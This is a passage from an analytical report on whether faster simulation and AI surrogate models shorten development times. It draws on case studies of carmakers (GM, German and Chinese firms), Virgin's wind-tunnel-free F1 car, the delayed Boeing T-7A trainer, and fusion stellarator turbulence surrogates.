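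If the company in the example keeps its 12-month simulation stage and fills it with hundreds of thousands of runs, the car still takes 48 months and the cycle speed-up is 1. The extra runs may well make the car lighter or safer, but that alone doesn't finish the project sooner. They may also remove a later prototype round, which would save some time.

Surveys by companies with a commercial interest suggest that much of the gain is going into extra designs. SimScale (2026), which sells simulation software, surveyed 350 senior engineering leaders and reports that many teams now revise designs daily or several times a day, and so test more configurations in each development cycle. Wilde (2026), a vice president at SimScale, estimates in *How AI is Redefining the Future of Engineering Design* that teams explore three times as many design variants, but this doesn't show whether products launch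 sooner. Companies do seem to want to save time. Respondents to a survey reported in McKinsey's *On the brink of a revolution?* named faster time to market as the main value of simulation, ahead of better product performance. Only 5% of them used AI simulation at scale, though, so few can have seen its full effect on a schedule.

Engineers may also use the gain for more thorough analysis, as Bell Helicopter's engineers did with NASTRAN. At Porsche, according to *Facing Future Challenges in Crash Simulation Engineering*, crash models became much better at prediction but also more detailed, and engineers had more crash situations to analyse. Managing the added detail and analyses can distract them from developing the car.

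### Slow steps around the solver

The example so far assumes that all 12 months of simulation are spent waiting for the solver. In practice, people spend most of that time preparing models and reading results. Tech-Clarity's *Addressing the Bottlenecks of FEA Simulation* (2016) surveyed over 160 manufacturers and found that they divided their simulation time as follows. The last column applies these shares to the 12 months.

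| Activity | Share of simulation time | Months out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model | 38% | 4.6 |
| Sending it to the solver | 8% | 1.0 |
| Waiting for the solver | 23% | 2.8 |
| Working through the results | 25% | 3.0 |
| Other | 6% | 0.7 |

With these shares, a 900-fold run speed-up saves 2.8 months instead of 12. The programme takes about 45 months, a cycle speed-up of 1.06. If the plan had two six-month rounds of simulation, each would now take about 4.6 months. The company could finish both rounds earlier, but it couldn't fit a full third round into the original year.

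The survey is ten years old and covers many industries. A crash team with 15-hour runs probably spends more of its time waiting than the average manufacturer did. But Hardwick and colleagues also found that preparing the geometry and mesh was the largest part of the analysts' work at Sandia. *Empirical Study of Car Crash Simulation Analysis within the Development Phase* (2019) followed a simulation team at a car company and describes reviewing crash results as hard work because there is so much data and so many people have to work on it together.

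Agents could save more preparation time than surrogates. In Tech-Clarity's survey, cleaning up the geometry and making the mesh took 63% of preparation time. If agents did both almost instantly, the company would save another 2.9 months, shortening the programme to about 42 months. An engineer would still have to check that the agent had meshed the right object.

### Work that was never on the critical path

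Faster simulation may also save little or nothing because the project is waiting for something else. Suppose that while the engineers do their 12 months of simulation, a supplier spends nine months developing the battery, and the next stage needs both. Making the simulation instant saves only three months, because the next stage still has to wait for the battery. If the battery took 14 months, speeding up the simulation would save nothing, because the simulation would not be on the critical path.

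Projects in the same company can also delay each other. *From Project to Process Management* models a development organisation as a network of workstations, where each project is either being worked on or waiting for people and equipment that other projects also need. A team that finishes its simulations early may just join the queue for the prototype workshop sooner.

More simulation can even lengthen that queue, if engineers find more promising designs and want to build them. Suppose a prototype part takes a week to make on average. In the simplest textbook model, the average wait before work starts is four weeks when the workshop is busy 80% of the time, and nine weeks when it is busy 90% of the time. That increase in the wait comes from only about an eighth more work.

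### What a company would have to measure

A company can use the solver's logs to measure how much faster its simulations run, but to measure how much sooner a car goes on sale, it needs consistent start and end points. In the car study that Thomke describes, development time ran from the start of the concept to the first retail sale. Industry journals often count from programme approval to the start of production. That period is much shorter, and a company can shorten it further just by doing more of the work before approval.

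It also has to compare similar projects. A car that reuses most of its predecessor's parts will take less time to develop, whatever software its engineers use. Thomke and Fujimoto estimated how long each project should take based on its share of new parts, size class and other features, then compared the actual time with that estimate.

Within a project, managers should record when each step starts and ends, how much of that time is work and how much is queueing, and which later steps are waiting for it. From these records they can calculate f and see whether simulation was on the critical path and, if so, what replaced it there. They also need to know how many designs the engineers simulated. If the simulation stage takes as long as before but covers three times as many designs, the company has used the faster simulation to explore more designs instead of finishing sooner. If the stage is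 shorter but the launch date hasn't moved, the delay is in another chain of work or in a queue.

To find out whether simulation has removed physical work, the company should count its prototype rounds and record when it found each fault, whether it had already ordered the tools by then, and how much work it had to redo. Fewer rounds and earlier discoveries would be good evidence that simulation is saving more than the formula predicts. The company has to keep counting faults after the launch, because if it dropped a prototype round too soon, some of the faults it missed will turn up in customers' cars.

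## Have carmakers shortened development by testing in software?

The car industry should be a favourable case for simulation. Carmakers have simulated crashes since the 1980s, they repeatedly develop similar products, and they have decades of physical tests to check their software against. Some now develop a car in half the time their rivals need. Simulation seems to account for a third to a half of that gap at most, and the rest comes from how the companies design, buy and organise.

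### Development times since the 1980s

No single survey covers the whole period, so the table below combines several sources. The Japanese figure for the 1980s is an estimate from MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Limits of “Lean”*. The Western figure is the Japanese one plus about 12 months, which was the real Japanese advantage according to *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development* (Clark and Fujimoto, 1989). The recent figures come from McKinsey's *Automotive product development* and from a Reuters investigation published in Mwanaspoti as *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*.

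| Period | Carmakers | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Japanese | about 42 months |
| 1980s | US and European | about 54 months |
| Mid-2020s | Established companies | 40 to 50 months, sometimes more |
| Mid-2020s | New Chinese electric-car makers | about 24 months |
| Mid-2020s | Fastest Chinese projects | 18 months |

By this rough comparison, established carmakers have gained little in forty years. The surveys may start counting at different points, so a difference of a few months means nothing. Development times also changed within that period. Some Japanese companies cut the engineering stage to 20 months or less in the mid-1990s, and Ellison, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, found that US and European firms had made up much of their lag behind Japan. They attributed the improvement to changes in the use of suppliers,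 more overlap between project phases, and different project management, none of which is a simulation tool.

Simulation became much faster and more detailed over the same forty years. In the 1980s, according to the engineering firm TECOSIM's *History of crash tests*, a few carmakers began to simulate single parts, such as the long beams at the front of a car, and their computers could only replay real crash tests at low resolution. By 1988 a model of a car body had about 10,000 elements, and *FEM CRASH* (1988) reports that computing the 40,000 time steps of one crash overnight required a supercomputer. The bare body that GM and NVIDIA simulated in 2025 had about 400,000 mesh points, and each run took ten minutes.

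Short schedules also pushed companies into simulating, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. Kaiser (1992), in *Some Examples of Numerical Simulation in Vehicle Safety Development*, gives "ever-decreasing development time" as the reason engineers had to study crash behaviour while a car was still a concept and they had no prototype to crash. So even if companies that simulated more had also finished sooner, tight deadlines might have led them to simulate more.

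The best defence of simulation is that cars have become much harder to develop. A 1985 car had very little software and had to pass far fewer crash tests. Volkswagen's head of vehicle safety, Markus Biewendt, told Grant (2021), in *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing*, that simulation had saved some prototypes over the years, but cars had become more complex and engineers had more kinds of crash to cover. Without simulation, today's cars might take six or seven years to develop. That is plausible, but there is no group of modern carmakers working without simulation to compare with.

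### The German crash-simulation study

*The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, by Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt, draws on 29 in-depth interviews rather than a comparison of companies' development schedules. The interviewees were experts from all the major German carmakers and from American universities. The paper covers about 35 years and uses landmark projects to show what crash simulation had meant to each company. Spethmann and colleagues also published this account as a journal article in 2009.

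The paper divides those years into five phases, each of which brought a profound change in either productivity or the engineers' ability to solve problems. Higher productivity shortens the crash analysis itself. Better problem-solving makes the car safer, but it shortens the project only if it prevents a later round of rework.

Spethmann and colleagues argue that a company must understand what triggered these changes and what the tool requires before it can get the full benefit. This fits the earlier finding that Japanese firms with cruder crash models stayed ahead of Western firms with better ones.

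Interviews are good evidence that crash simulation changed how engineers work, but weak evidence about whether it shortened development, because specialists who have spent their careers using a tool may overrate it and the study has no comparison group. German carmakers did set out to save time. *20 Years of Crash Simulation at Opel* describes strong demand, under growing economic pressure, for standard simulation methods throughout development. BMW went further after 2006. According to SIMULIA, which sells the software involved, BMW moved from a process with physical prototypes at its key milestones to one that aims to do largely without them (*Predictive Crashworthiness Simulation in a Virtual Design Process without Hardware Testing*).

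Yet *Collaboration between conceptual design phase, CAD-modelling and crash simulation in automotive engineering* (2026) lists slow development, compared with other carmakers, among the German industry's pressing problems. Decades of crash simulation evidently did not make German companies faster than their competitors. Those competitors had the same kind of software, so simulation may have helped everyone about equally.

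### General Motors in 2026

GM's aerodynamics work is the clearest case of AI removing a delay. Designers used to send a car's outer surface to the engineers, who simulated the airflow and replied with a drag figure days or weeks later. By then the designers had often changed the surface, so some of the analysis was of an outdated shape. A full loop took about two weeks. GM has now trained a surrogate on its own airflow simulations, and it predicts the drag in about a minute, so a designer and an aerodynamicist can adjust the roofline together at one screen. Rene Strauss, who directs virtual integration engineering, calls the new loop "instant" in GM (2026).

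This saves computing time and also removes the wait between departments and the wasted analysis. But GM does not report how many of these loops a car needs, or how often the rest of the project was waiting for one. To shorten a four-year programme to two years, a company has to remove 24 months from the critical path. Saving two weeks per loop could account for all of that only if the old programme contained about 52 loops, one after another, with no other work under way.

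GM has finished some of what it talks about and is still aiming for the rest:

| Step | Before | GM's figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof-crush analysis | 8 to 40 hours | under 5 minutes | in use |
| Aerodynamic design loop | about 2 weeks | about a minute | in use |
| Next battery, from pack concept to programme approval | not given | 1 month | done, with volume production due in 2028 |
| Hummer EV, whole vehicle | usually 4 to 6 years | 20 months | done once |
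| All vehicles | usually 4 to 6 years | about 2 years | target |

The target has no deadline. Gosselin (2026) points out in *GM mise sur la simulation assistée par IA* that GM's measured gains are for individual stages, and that the company does not claim to have developed its 2027 Silverado pickup in 24 months. The Silverado is also a redesign, on an architecture that early reviewers found familiar, so it would be an easy test even if GM published its development time.

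GM developed the Hummer EV in under two years. It arrived in 2021, well before GM announced its current AI tools, and Miami Herald's *GM Wants Hummer EV Speed To Make Two-Year Car Development The Norm* quotes Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, as saying that the team did "a number of Herculean things" to manage it. Anderson expects the new tools to let every team match that pace without such extraordinary effort. He may be right, but the Hummer shows what GM can do for one favoured project, and GM cannot give every project priority access to its best engineers and workshops.

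GM's battery still needs a lot of work after a very large simulation effort. GM simulated more than 300,000 designs before it built a cell, using 300 million hours of processor time, and the team went from its first concept for the pack to formal approval in a month. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs* that volume production will still not start until 2028. The cells use a manganese-rich chemistry that has tended to wear out early and lose voltage. GM believes it has solved this, but its battery chief, Kurt Kelty, says that most of the industry considers the chemistry a long shot and that GM committed to it with perhaps 60% to 70% of the data. The remaining evidence has to come from real cells, which GM will make at a $900 million complex in Warren, Michigan.

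Engines are similar. According to reports from a GM event in October 2026, two new V8s took about a third of the usual development time, although GM's press releases do not repeat this. GM still ran the engines for more than 100,000 hours on test stands and about 2.6 million km on the road, according to Gosselin. One engine running day and night would take over eleven years to reach 100,000 hours, but a hundred engines running at once would take about six weeks. Carmakers can therefore shorten some physical tests by paying for more hardware and running it side by side, without simulating anything.

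The larger savings would come from dropping rounds of prototypes. Jason Fischer, who leads GM's use of AI in engineering, showed Lichtenberg a digital car that slid off a course of cones until engineers retuned it in software. He said the same work would take months with a real car. GM increasingly uses prototypes to confirm a design rather than to find its faults. It still builds them, and it states in Fischer's article that "physical testing remains essential". GM has not published prototype counts that would show whether it now needs fewer rounds.

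GM also holds weekly reviews of the "tall pole", meaning whatever is slowing each job down. These reviews may be as useful as the surrogates, since they direct effort to the steps that determine when a job finishes.

### Why Chinese carmakers are faster

McKinsey is the only source that separately estimates how many months of development each practice could save. Its consultants studied the practices of the new Chinese companies and of Western newcomers such as Tesla, using company announcements, outside data and interviews with industry experts.

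| Practice | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More virtual and automated testing | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 |
| Making more parts in-house, and closer work with suppliers | 3–4 |
| Faster and cheaper tooling | 1–4 |
| Fewer models and more shared parts | 1–3 |
| Quicker decisions and tighter project management | 1–3 |
| Total | 18–35 |

Testing is the largest item, making up half of the total if all the low estimates are right and just under a third if all the high ones are. A company with a 45-month development cycle that copied only this practice would need about 35 months, a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

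Even that probably overstates the effect of simulation, because the item also includes automated testing. The new Chinese companies do 65% of their testing with software and virtual prototypes, against 40% to 50% in other regions, and they have automated somewhat more of their testing. But some of the time saved on tooling also depends on virtual tests, which let toolmakers start earlier. The estimates must also overlap, since their upper total of 35 months is more than the whole gap between the fast companies and the slow ones. I would not rely on any single row of this table, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for simulation to be the main cause.

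Western companies also gain much of this speed when they move a project to China. Renault developed its new Twingo there in 21 months, and Volkswagen developed a car with the Chinese company Xpeng in 24, according to Carscoops' *Chinese Brands Got So Fast At Developing New Cars* (2026). Both companies had already been simulating cars for decades, so the different suppliers, platforms and working habits in China probably made more difference than any change of software. Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark* reports that engineers near Shanghai at the parts maker Bosch redesigned an electrical connector in six months, about half the time a German team would have taken.

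Long hours are part of the explanation. At one research centre of the carmaker Geely, Transport Topics found extra shifts and lights that sometimes stay on all night. But long hours can't be the whole explanation, because McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* finds that the new electric-car makers are up to twice as fast as other carmakers in China.

Shared platforms reduce the amount of simulation and testing each new car needs. Caixin Global's *Chinese Automakers' Need for Speed Comes With a Price* (2026) explains that a company can develop the electronic architecture for one car and then use it in several others. Engineers also use temporary dies to make prototype parts before the permanent dies are ready. Reusing platforms also helps companies bring out many models at once. Gosselin reports that BYD, China's largest carmaker, won approval for 38 passenger models in the year before October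 2025, while Volkswagen won approval for six. BYD's count reflects how many projects it runs in parallel as well as how long each one takes.

Running tests in parallel can shorten physical testing within a single project. Autocar Professional's *How Chinese car companies are forcing faster development times* describes Western engineers who wanted 24 months and Chinese colleagues who thought six would be enough if they tested different elements at the same time. The person who told the story admired the Chinese engineers' approach but attributed it partly to naivety about what would work.

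Companies can also launch sooner by leaving some improvements until afterwards, because they can send software updates to cars already on the road. Chery, another Chinese carmaker, changed hardware almost as quickly. It gave its Omoda 5 new steering, brakes, dampers and tyres for Europe, and was shipping the revised car less than two months after an all-night session on the problem. A Chery engineer quoted by Farm Equipment thought other carmakers would need well over a year.

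Some of the time saved has left customers with less reliable cars. Caixin Global cites the survey firm J.D. Power's finding that electric and plug-in cars in China have significantly more reliability problems than conventional ones, and links this partly to short development cycles and too little durability testing. From January 2027, Chinese regulators will require at least 15,000 km of reliability testing for these cars, and Carscoops reports a proposal to raise that to 30,000 km. At 500 km a day, the longer test would take 60 days, which is a small part of a two-year programme but one that a faster surrogate model can't shorten.

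AI may still shorten development at the fast companies. The Chinese carmakers' association and IAT, the design firm that worked with Baidu on drag prediction, think it could help cut the typical Chinese cycle from about two years to 18 months, a further speed-up of 1.33 times. This is a forecast, and IAT sells design services that use AI.

### A racing car designed without a wind tunnel

A carmaker's development work always depends on prototypes, suppliers and management as well as simulation, but one Formula One team used simulation alone to shape a car. Nick Wirth used only computational fluid dynamics to shape the VR-01, which the new Virgin Racing team unveiled in February 2010. According to RNZ's *Virgin Racing F1 launch their new car* (2010), every team used such simulations, but until then they had always combined them with wind-tunnel data from scale models.

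Wirth had already used the method successfully in American sports-car racing, and it suited a small budget. Virgin had 45 million euros for the season, and Motor Sport's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?* lists doing without a wind tunnel among the team's biggest savings. RNZ's *Virgin car takes to the track* (2010) reports that the car took ten months to develop. Others in the sport had doubts, including Tony Fernandes, who ran the rival Lotus team. He said in Shine's *Virgin's chief designer has no time for tunnel vision*, "You've got to have a wind tunnel."

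The car finished last in the 2010 constructors' championship. Wirth designed the 2011 car in the same way, and in its first six races neither driver started higher than the tenth row of the grid. The team then parted with Wirth. AIwire's *Virgin’s CFD Experiment Loses Momentum* (2011) attributes the split to two disappointing seasons with cars designed by simulation alone.

The results don't prove that the airflow simulations were wrong. One of the car's best-known faults was a fuel tank that was too small, which a wind tunnel would not have revealed. The *2010 Grand Prix Review* adds that the team needed better hydraulics and reliability. Virgin was a new team with little money, and might have come last even if it had used a wind tunnel.

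Racing is also a harsh test, because a car only a few per cent slower than the best starts near the back, whereas a family car with slightly too much drag still sells. Virgin had no independent check on its aerodynamics before it built the VR-01. When the car proved slow, the engineers had no wind tunnel measurements to help them tell an error in the simulation from a fault elsewhere in the car, and they designed its successor with the same method.

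## Why was the digitally designed T-7A aircraft late?

The T-7A Red Hawk is a two-seat jet that Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed to train American fighter pilots. It became the US Air Force's best-known example of *digital engineering*, which includes simulation and in which designers, factories and customers work from shared computer models of an aircraft instead of drawings and documents. The first T-7s were flying quickly, but the Air Force now expects the trainer to be ready about three years later than first planned. Some of the delay came from faults that only physical tests revealed. Much of the rest came from missing parts, too few people and arguments over the contract.

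### What Boeing promised and what improved

Before it had a contract, Boeing designed and built two prototypes in under 36 months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Boeing Unlikely to Meet Revised T-7 Schedule*. It first flew them in late 2016. The Air Force chose Boeing in September 2018 and plans to buy 351 aircraft and 46 ground simulators. Boeing had bid as much as $10 billion less than the Air Force expected to pay, because it was counting on savings it had not yet made.

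Boeing says the digital design did save time. Park reports in *Boeing Delivers First Jet Trainer To Air Force, But Delays Continue* that, by the company's figures, the T-7A took 80% fewer hours to assemble than "traditional" aircraft programmes and half the time to develop and verify its software.

The assembly figure is easy to believe. According to *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, suppliers drill the holes in parts before delivery. They do this so accurately that mechanics no longer have to drill by hand for tens of thousands of fasteners on each aircraft. But this saving depends on the model giving the exact position of each hole, which is much easier than predicting airflow over a wing.

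It also did little to shorten the schedule. Boeing had largely finished assembling five test aircraft by February 2023, but the Air Force would not accept them or let its pilots fly them until the ejection seats were safer, so finishing assembly sooner would only have lengthened the wait.

The prototypes also helped less than the speed of their construction suggests. *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, a yearly review by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes them as "substantially different" from the five test aircraft. The office will not use the prototypes' flight data in its final evaluation.

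### How the dates slipped

The T-7A's delays since 2018, when the Air Force awarded Boeing the contract, are a fairer measure of Boeing and of digital design than its delay against the first estimate. GAO reported in 2023 that the trainer was nearly ten years behind that estimate, which dates from 2010 and projected that the aircraft would be in service by July 2017, fourteen months before the contract award.

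| Milestone | Original plan | Plan in early 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to start production | December 2023 | February 2025 | made in April 2026 |
| End of developmental testing | not given | August 2024 | April 2028 for most of it, May 2029 for the rest |
| Initial operating capability | 2024 | January 2027 | autumn 2027 |

The T-7A reaches initial operating capability when the Air Force has 14 aircraft ready to train pilots. The Air Force moved the target from 2024 to 2026, and then in April 2023 to early 2027. Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026) gives the current target as autumn 2027, with the first new pilots flying the aircraft in spring 2028. GAO lists a date of March 2026 in the 2018 plan, but this was probably the latest acceptable date rather than the target. Measured from March 2026, the trainer is only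 about a year and a half late.

Developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults and correct them, has slipped furthest. Boeing's January 2023 schedule showed this testing ending in August 2024. Three years later, the Air Force expected to finish most of it by April 2028, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The end date had moved back by three years and eight months, so the programme was further from finishing its tests than it had been in January 2023.

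In April 2026, the Air Force decided to start production anyway, two years before most of the testing is due to end, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines*. This gets aircraft to pilots sooner, but if a late test reveals a fault, Boeing may have to modify aircraft it has already built. GAO found in 2018 that the F-35 programme faced $1.4 billion in extra costs for that reason.

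### Faults that only tests revealed

Problems with the ejection seats were the first to delay flight testing. When a T-7A pilot ejects, an explosive cord breaks the canopy, rockets push the seat out, and software decides when to open the parachute. To test this, engineers fix a cockpit to a sled on rails, strap in dummies fitted with instruments, drive the sled down the track and fire the seats. In tests before February 2023, the blast pressure in the cockpit was high enough to cause concussion in more than 20% of ejections, above the 5% limit. Large pieces of canopy stuck to some of the dummies. If the seat was out of line when the parachute opened, the jolt could injure or kill the pilot.

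Simulation alone could not have shown whether the seats were safe. It can calculate the blast pressure inside a cockpit, but Boeing and Air Force officials told GAO that there is little test data on how such pressure injures the brain in an enclosed space. Without that data, nobody can validate a prediction of concussion. In 2016, the year the prototypes first flew, the Air Force had also tightened its safety rule to limit moderate injuries such as concussion as well as incapacitating ones.

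Each round of testing and correction was slow. After a sled test in late 2021, the programme took more than 15 months to study the results, agree on changes and test again in February 2023. That year it wanted at least seven more tests and planned one every three months, which would have taken just under two years. Comoglio (2026), in *US Air Force Completes Final T-7A Red Hawk Escape System Sled Test*, reports that the final test, at a simulated 550 knots (about 1,020 km/h), came nearly four years after the February 2023 test.

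Flight tests revealed another problem. The T-7A has to be highly manoeuvrable at a 25-degree angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At high angles, especially at low speeds, air flowed across the aircraft in ways the engineers had not expected, and the wings moved when they should not have. A programme engineer told GAO that this behaviour is hard to predict with either a wind tunnel or a computer model. Raj found the same weakness in the codes that engineers used for the F-22 and F-35. More time in the wind tunnel might not have caught the problem.

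Engineers expected to correct the wing movement by changing the flight control software instead of redesigning the aircraft, but software changes still take time. In 2023 Boeing planned to finish this software by the middle of the year. Air Force experts expected it to need five or six more versions at about six months each, or two and a half to three years. By early 2026 Boeing estimated that the aircraft needed five more software releases before it would be usable for training.

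Boeing's claim to have halved software development time may still be true. A company can write and check each version twice as fast and still make little overall progress if it has to fly the aircraft to learn what the next version should correct. The test office warns that most of the remaining flight tests could lead to further software changes.

### What better models might have prevented

Few of the delays were clearly avoidable with better simulation. The best candidate is the delay caused by the explosive cord, which Boeing's design coiled directly above the pilot's head. This position reduced the chance of a very large piece of canopy hitting the pilot but concentrated the blast in the most sensitive part of the cockpit. An independent study that Boeing commissioned in 2022 noted that fairly small design changes could make the pilot much safer. A blast simulation might have drawn attention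 to the coil before the first sled test, even if it couldn't have predicted how many pilots would be concussed.

Leaking panels are a weaker candidate. Breaking Defense reported in June 2026 that the aircraft could not fly in rain, because some outer access panels did not seal properly and water could damage the systems behind them. Engineers had to tape up the aircraft for climate tests. A computer model can show whether a panel fits its opening, but whether the real seal keeps water out also depends on how the factory makes and installs it.

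Better digital records would probably have saved more time than better simulation. The contract required Boeing to give the Air Force a list of the parts needed to build and maintain the aircraft. By January 2023, more than three years after the deadline, Boeing had delivered only about a third of the list. A government source told Breaking Defense that a key problem was Boeing "not knowing what they built". The source said that when a test revealed a fault, the company took an enormous amount of time to work out what to do about it.

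A *digital thread* is meant to prevent this by connecting data from design, manufacture, testing and maintenance so that everyone involved can find it. GAO reports that the T-7A programme uses a digital model but has no plans for a digital thread or a digital twin. A source with direct knowledge of the programme told Breaking Defense, "The Air Force has no digital anything for the T-7." This is probably an exaggeration, but without a digital thread or twin, the T-7A is a poor test of digital engineering as GAO defines it.

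### The contract, spare parts and staff

Boeing agreed to develop the T-7A largely at fixed prices, so it pays for most overruns itself. Its losses on the programme had reached $3.2 billion by June 2026. Boeing therefore has good reason to dispute any extra work, and it has argued with the Air Force over injury standards, parts data and manufacturing rules. One of these disputes caused part of the 15-month gap between sled tests. Officials told GAO that cooperation improved after the Air Force agreed to pay for a study of the escape system and more sled tests, under a $9 million contract.

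Confidence in digital design may have made this worse. Boeing bid low partly because it expected large savings, which left less money for problems that its models had not predicted. A higher bid might have lost the competition, but it would have given the programme more room for extra tests.

Test aircraft also spent too much time on the ground. Between October 2019 and February 2023, weather, maintenance and operational problems limited Boeing to 42% of the 794 flights it had planned with the two prototypes. It kept one flying by taking parts from the other. In March 2026 the programme was still moving parts between aircraft, and a staff shortage was worsening its backlog of analysis.

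GAO's 2026 report attributes the latest testing delays largely to extra engineering analysis, too few aircraft available to fly, and software that took longer than expected. Faster simulation might help with some of the analysis, but it would not supply the spare parts and mechanics needed to keep aircraft flying, and the software depends partly on test flight results.

The causes of the delay overlap too much to assign each a number of months. If the ejection seats had passed their first test, Air Force pilots could have started flying the test aircraft sooner, but they would still have run into the parts shortage and the unfinished software. Removing one cause would therefore have saved less time than that cause seems to have added.

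### Was digital design over-hyped?

In May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, conceded that the promise of digital design had been "over-hyped", as Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* reports. He said that it was very efficient compared with moving piles of documents around, but that it doesn't help with "a design that's different than anything you've ever done before". Engineers still have to test such a design to learn how it will work. Kendall did not expect digital methods to radically cut the time or cost of developing the B-21 bomber or the Air Force's next fighter.

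His reason fits the escape system and the wing movement well, because in both cases engineers lacked data or reliable models for the conditions that mattered. It doesn't explain the spare parts, the contract disputes or the leaking panels, which could have delayed even a familiar aircraft.

Kendall's reason applies most strongly to breakthroughs, but the T-7A also suggests that a first working example can skip many slow steps. The prototypes flew within three years of the start of design, and most of the trouble came later, while Boeing and the Air Force were turning them into an aircraft safe enough for hundreds of students. A team that only had to show that its machine worked could have stopped after the first flight in 2016. This is only weak evidence, because a trainer jet with a proven engine is much easier to get working than, say, a fusion power station.

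GAO is more hopeful about digital methods than Kendall was. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that leading companies develop products quickly by repeating a cycle of design, validation and production, and it recommends that the F-35 programme make more use of digital models that developers can test in simulation. This contradicts Kendall less than it seems to, because the companies still validate their designs, and they also start with a small set of essential features and improve the product later. GAO recommends these practices together, so its finding does not show how much of the speed comes from simulation.

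Military programmes that have clearly saved time this way are hard to find. Rodney Stevens, who oversees the Air Force's training aircraft, credits digital tools with speeding up the T-7A's design. Among newer programmes, the best candidate is the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which Bell is developing as a faster, longer-range alternative to the Black Hawk helicopter. The Army calls it a "pathfinder" for digital engineering. Bell delivered two virtual prototypes in July 2025, and Army leaders have moved the planned start of production forward by 18 months.

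It is too early to count that as time saved. The aircraft isn't due to fly until early 2028, and GAO does not attribute the new date to digital engineering. The programme's 2024 analysis found that production could start up to 18 months late. Officials said that the rush to deliver the first physical prototype had limited their ability to reduce its weight, which threatens its planned performance.

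The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile programme also has a tight schedule despite good digital tools, including a digital thread that receives simulation results from a single detailed model. Officials told GAO that the schedule had effectively no margin left, even after they cut the planned flight tests from seven to five. Breaking Defense reports that one serious failure would probably prevent them from finishing all five in time.

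### The 12-year average

Major US weapons programmes are getting slower on average. In its 2026 report, GAO put the average expected time from the start of a programme to its first usable capability at just over 12 years, up from the year before. The 43 programmes that had delivered took about 11 years on average, while 17 that had not yet delivered were expected to take more than 12. The true average may be longer, because the figure excludes six programmes without a new date.

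This counts against the view that digital engineering has already transformed weapons development. But it can't show that simulation failed, because few of these programmes have used digital engineering fully. Of the 48 that GAO examined for good practice, only four had or planned a complete digital twin, and all four were still working out how to carry out their plans. Programmes without one may still use a great deal of simulation, but GAO's average combines heavy and light users.

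The mix of programmes also changes from year to year and includes submarines and satellites as well as aircraft, so the average can rise because a slow programme is added or a quick one leaves. GAO attributes individual delays to causes including immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. Simulation might have shortened some of these delays, and the average might have been 14 years without it.

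If the T-7A is ready in autumn 2027, it will have taken nine years from the contract, two fewer than the typical programme that has already delivered. This is not a great achievement, since a trainer should be quicker to develop than a submarine, but it shows that a programme can be late mainly because its first schedule was too optimistic.

The average also reflects old decisions, because a programme that delivers in 2026 after 12 years began in 2014, well before current AI surrogates existed. The Pentagon has required digital engineering only in programmes that began after 21 December 2023, and the official in charge can grant an exception. At the current average, the first of those programmes will deliver around the end of 2035.

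## Can simulation bring fusion power forward?

Boeing and Saab knew that a jet trainer could work before they designed one, but fusion engineers can't be sure that a fusion power plant can work, because nobody has yet built one that supplies electricity. AI has made some fusion simulations tens of times faster and others more than a million times faster. Engineers still have to build each new machine to find out whether its fuel behaves as predicted, and building one can take most of a decade.

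### What a fusion machine has to achieve

Most planned fusion plants would release energy by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into helium. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million °C before enough of them collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. MIT's *Fusion Energy Within Reach* explains that no solid could withstand the plasma, so magnetic fields hold it away from the walls.

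The machine then has to keep the plasma hot and dense for long enough. Physicists measure its success by Q, the power released by fusion divided by the power used to heat the plasma. A machine with a Q above 1 produces net fusion energy, but a power station needs a much higher Q because it also has to run its magnets and loses energy when it turns heat into electricity. *Machine-learning surrogate models for nonlinear energetic-particle transport predictions in ITER* (Ghai, Spong and colleagues, 2026) gives a Q of 20 to 50 for future reactors.

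In modern machines, most of the heat escapes through turbulence, and simulating turbulence in a plasma takes an unusual amount of computation. An airflow solver can use a single velocity at each point, but plasma particles at the same point move at many different speeds. A plasma solver has to track how many particles move at each speed, both along the magnetic field and around it, so it works in five dimensions, three of space and two of velocity. GX, a solver built for speed, needs about 12.6 million grid values to cover one thin tube of plasma, and it recalculates them until the turbulence settles into a steady average.

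The range of timescales adds to the computing required. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports that some plasma movements take microseconds, while the plasma as a whole changes over about a second. Researchers therefore simulate short periods of turbulence and pass the average heat flow to a second program, which calculates how the temperature changes. That calculation may need hundreds of turbulence runs.

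### Turbulence surrogates for stellarators

A *stellarator* is a ring-shaped machine that confines its plasma with twisted magnetic fields from outside coils. A *tokamak*, the more common type, also relies on a strong current through the plasma. Stellarator designers have thousands of numbers to adjust and can't reshape the coils after the machine is built, so they depend heavily on simulation. The designers of Wendelstein 7-X in Germany used simulation to reduce one kind of heat loss, and another kind, caused by turbulence, is now the main limit on the machine's performance.

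*AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (Churchill, Landreman and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate trained on more than 200,000 GX runs, covering about 23,000 magnetic shapes. On runs held back from training, its R² was 0.989. An earlier team had searched for a better shape by running GX at every step, which took 12 hours. A similar search with the surrogate took less than ten minutes, making it about 72 times faster. In a separate calculation of how the plasma's temperature develops, the surrogate took 4 minutes on one chip, while GX took 3 hours on 16, so the surrogate was 45 times faster and used 720 times less computing. The final temperatures agreed reasonably well.

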